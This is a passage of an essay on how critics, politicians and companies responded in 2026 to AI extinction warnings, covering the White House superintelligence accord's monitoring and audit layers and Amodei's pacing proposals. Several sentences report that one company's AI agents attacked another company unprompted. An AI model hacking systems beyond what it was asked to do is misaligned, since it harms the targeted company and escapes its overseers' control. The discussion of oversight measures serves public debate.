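Critics repeated the old accusations within days. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, told Fox News that effective altruism was the dominant culture at the AI labs. He called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" that had been predicting extinction since the early 2000s, before modern AI existed. Townhall (2026) quotes him at length and agrees with him.

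Sankar is right that the belief is older than the systems, and people who have predicted a catastrophe for twenty years may be too quick to see its first signs. But an old prediction can still be true, and in his remarks he didn't address the breach that Amodei had offered as evidence. Sankar's company sells the alternative he preferred, which he called a practical vision of AI that creates jobs and prosperity.

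Townhall made a conservative version of the argument that extinction warnings are a distraction. It said policymakers should focus on fraud, deepfakes, privacy and hacking, and argued that existing laws already cover many of these harms because "hacking remains illegal". That argument holds when a person uses AI to break into a computer, but it is less clear whom prosecutors should charge when AI agents attack a company without being asked to.

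Critics on the other side of politics also objected. Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher had set off the panic with claims that were "nothing new". It quoted Emily Bender, who had criticised the extinction statement in 2023, as complaining that journalists credulously treated people from the industry as experts and put critical voices in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that if regulation addresses a future fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans already had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the warnings gave them another reason for distrust.

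Media scholar Serazio (2026) made the most developed version of the sales-pitch charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that Coxon's warning closely resembled the pause letter, and that much more money was now at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public at a valuation of about a trillion dollars. Investors at that price need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and few claims imply more power than the ability to end civilisation. Serazio allows that the danger may also be real.

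The charge fits some speakers better than others. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay six before they own any of their stock, so he gave up a chance to profit. Amodei had more to gain from Anthropic's reputation, though a real slowdown would delay the products that investors are paying for. Altman said safety concerns would keep OpenAI from going public in 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A sceptic could answer that delay also makes a company look responsible. Serazio avoids the question of motive by saying such warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Under that definition, any warning about powerful AI is advertising, whatever the speaker does.

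Trump dismissed concerns about AI's dangers as "a hoax". Unlike Serazio and Bender, he did not suggest a different danger to worry about.

### The same message in a different year

In the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. In 2026, Sankar also ridiculed it, but Senator Cruz, a leading Republican, called it frightening. If the words alone had caused the earlier ridicule, Cruz should have ridiculed the idea too. The message explanation holds only if the effect of extinction framing depends on what listeners have already seen AI do.

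The episode also fits poorly with the simple explanation that more publicity brings more backlash. Coxon's posts reached far more people than most earlier warnings, yet he gained allies in both parties along with the usual insults. Nobody has counted the hostile and friendly reactions in each year, though, and a senator's support is easier to notice than officials who quietly stopped listening.

Too many things had changed for anyone to say which of them improved the reception. The models were more capable, and one company's agents had attacked another company. Current employees backed the warning, followed by chief executives. Voters disliked data centers, and an election was close. Amodei's demand was also milder, since he wanted a slower pace rather than the halt proposed in the 2023 letter. Comparing Engagious' two rounds of focus groups, both held before Coxon resigned, comes closest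 to testing the effect of the breach alone. Researchers could go further by showing people Coxon's words and separately varying whether the speaker is an employee or an activist and whether readers first learn about Hugging Face.

### The White House accord and the months after it

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

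- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

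The clause on unintended hacking reads like a response to the Hugging Face breach. But although Trump called the accord "morally binding", it creates no legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets up no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

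OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have made outside audits compulsory. In the accord, OpenAI and its competitors accepted outside assessment when each could choose its own assessor and would face no penalty for a bad result. This is good evidence for the stakes explanation, because the companies' willingness to accept a safety measure depended on whether anyone could enforce it. At the time, their own executives were warning about the danger in stronger terms than SB 1047 had used.

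An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Coxon and Sanders had used the word for something they said nobody should build yet, but the White House now applied it to products already on sale. A future call to ban superintelligence could therefore sound like a call to ban all AI.

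In November, after the elections, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. He said the accord advocated similar steps, although an auditor who reviews a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. He outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

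By December, people who fear extinction more than Amodei does were also criticising his proposals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices. The blogger replies that Anthropic also pulls them towards superintelligence by staying in front, and that the safety standard it sets for them is still "woefully inadequate".
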